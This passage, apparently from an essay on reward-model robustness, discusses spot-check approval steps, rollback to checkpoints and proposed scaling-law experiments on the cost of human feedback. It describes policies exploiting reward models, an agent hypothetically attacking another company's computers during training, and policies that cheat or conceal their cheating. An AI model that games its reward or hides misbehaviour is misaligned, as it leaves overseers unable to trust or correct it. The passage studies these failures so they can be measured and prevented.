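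Like any spot check, the approval step can miss rare exploits. If 500 random outputs contain no exploits, reviewers can conclude only that exploits probably occur in less than 0.6% of outputs, by the rule of three. Training would still reward any exploits they missed, and the next checkpoint would preserve them. Rollback also restores only the model, so if an agent had already attacked another company's computers during a discarded attempt, returning to the checkpoint would not undo the damage.

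The commenter asked what safety benefit would justify the cost, since only sample efficiency seemed to be at stake. The answer depends on whether an exploit leaves anything harmful behind after it is corrected. If it doesn't, rollback produces the same policy at greater expense.

One of Ye and Benton's tests resembled a single rollback. When they restarted the story-writing policy with the later proxies, it still achieved the full improvement, so it did not need to go through the earlier exploits and corrections to learn the task. But they compared story quality and did not look for hidden misbehaviour.

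### A measurement that could settle the dispute

The essay calls for *scaling laws* for robustness, formulas that describe how it changes as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly than general ability, the gap between them will widen. The most useful quantity for this dispute would be the number of new human judgements needed for each further gain in a policy's real performance, as measured by careful experts independently of the reward model.

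Researchers could measure how many judgements each gain takes for models of several sizes, on tasks the models can already do and tasks they have to learn. If the number stayed level or fell, the commenter would be right that feedback can keep up. If it multiplied with each gain, especially on the new tasks, cheaper judgements would only postpone the problem. If judgements became ten times cheaper, the same budget would pay for ten times as much progress if costs grew linearly, but only about three more gains if each gain doubled the cost of the next.

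Researchers could use the same experiment to compare ordinary online training with rollback. Gleave suggested measuring the robustness tax by the extra cost of rollback. To find out whether rollback makes a policy safer, researchers would train both policies to the same measured quality and then test them where the reward model is absent or wrong. If the policy that had practised exploits cheated or concealed its cheating more often, correcting the reward model would not have been enough.
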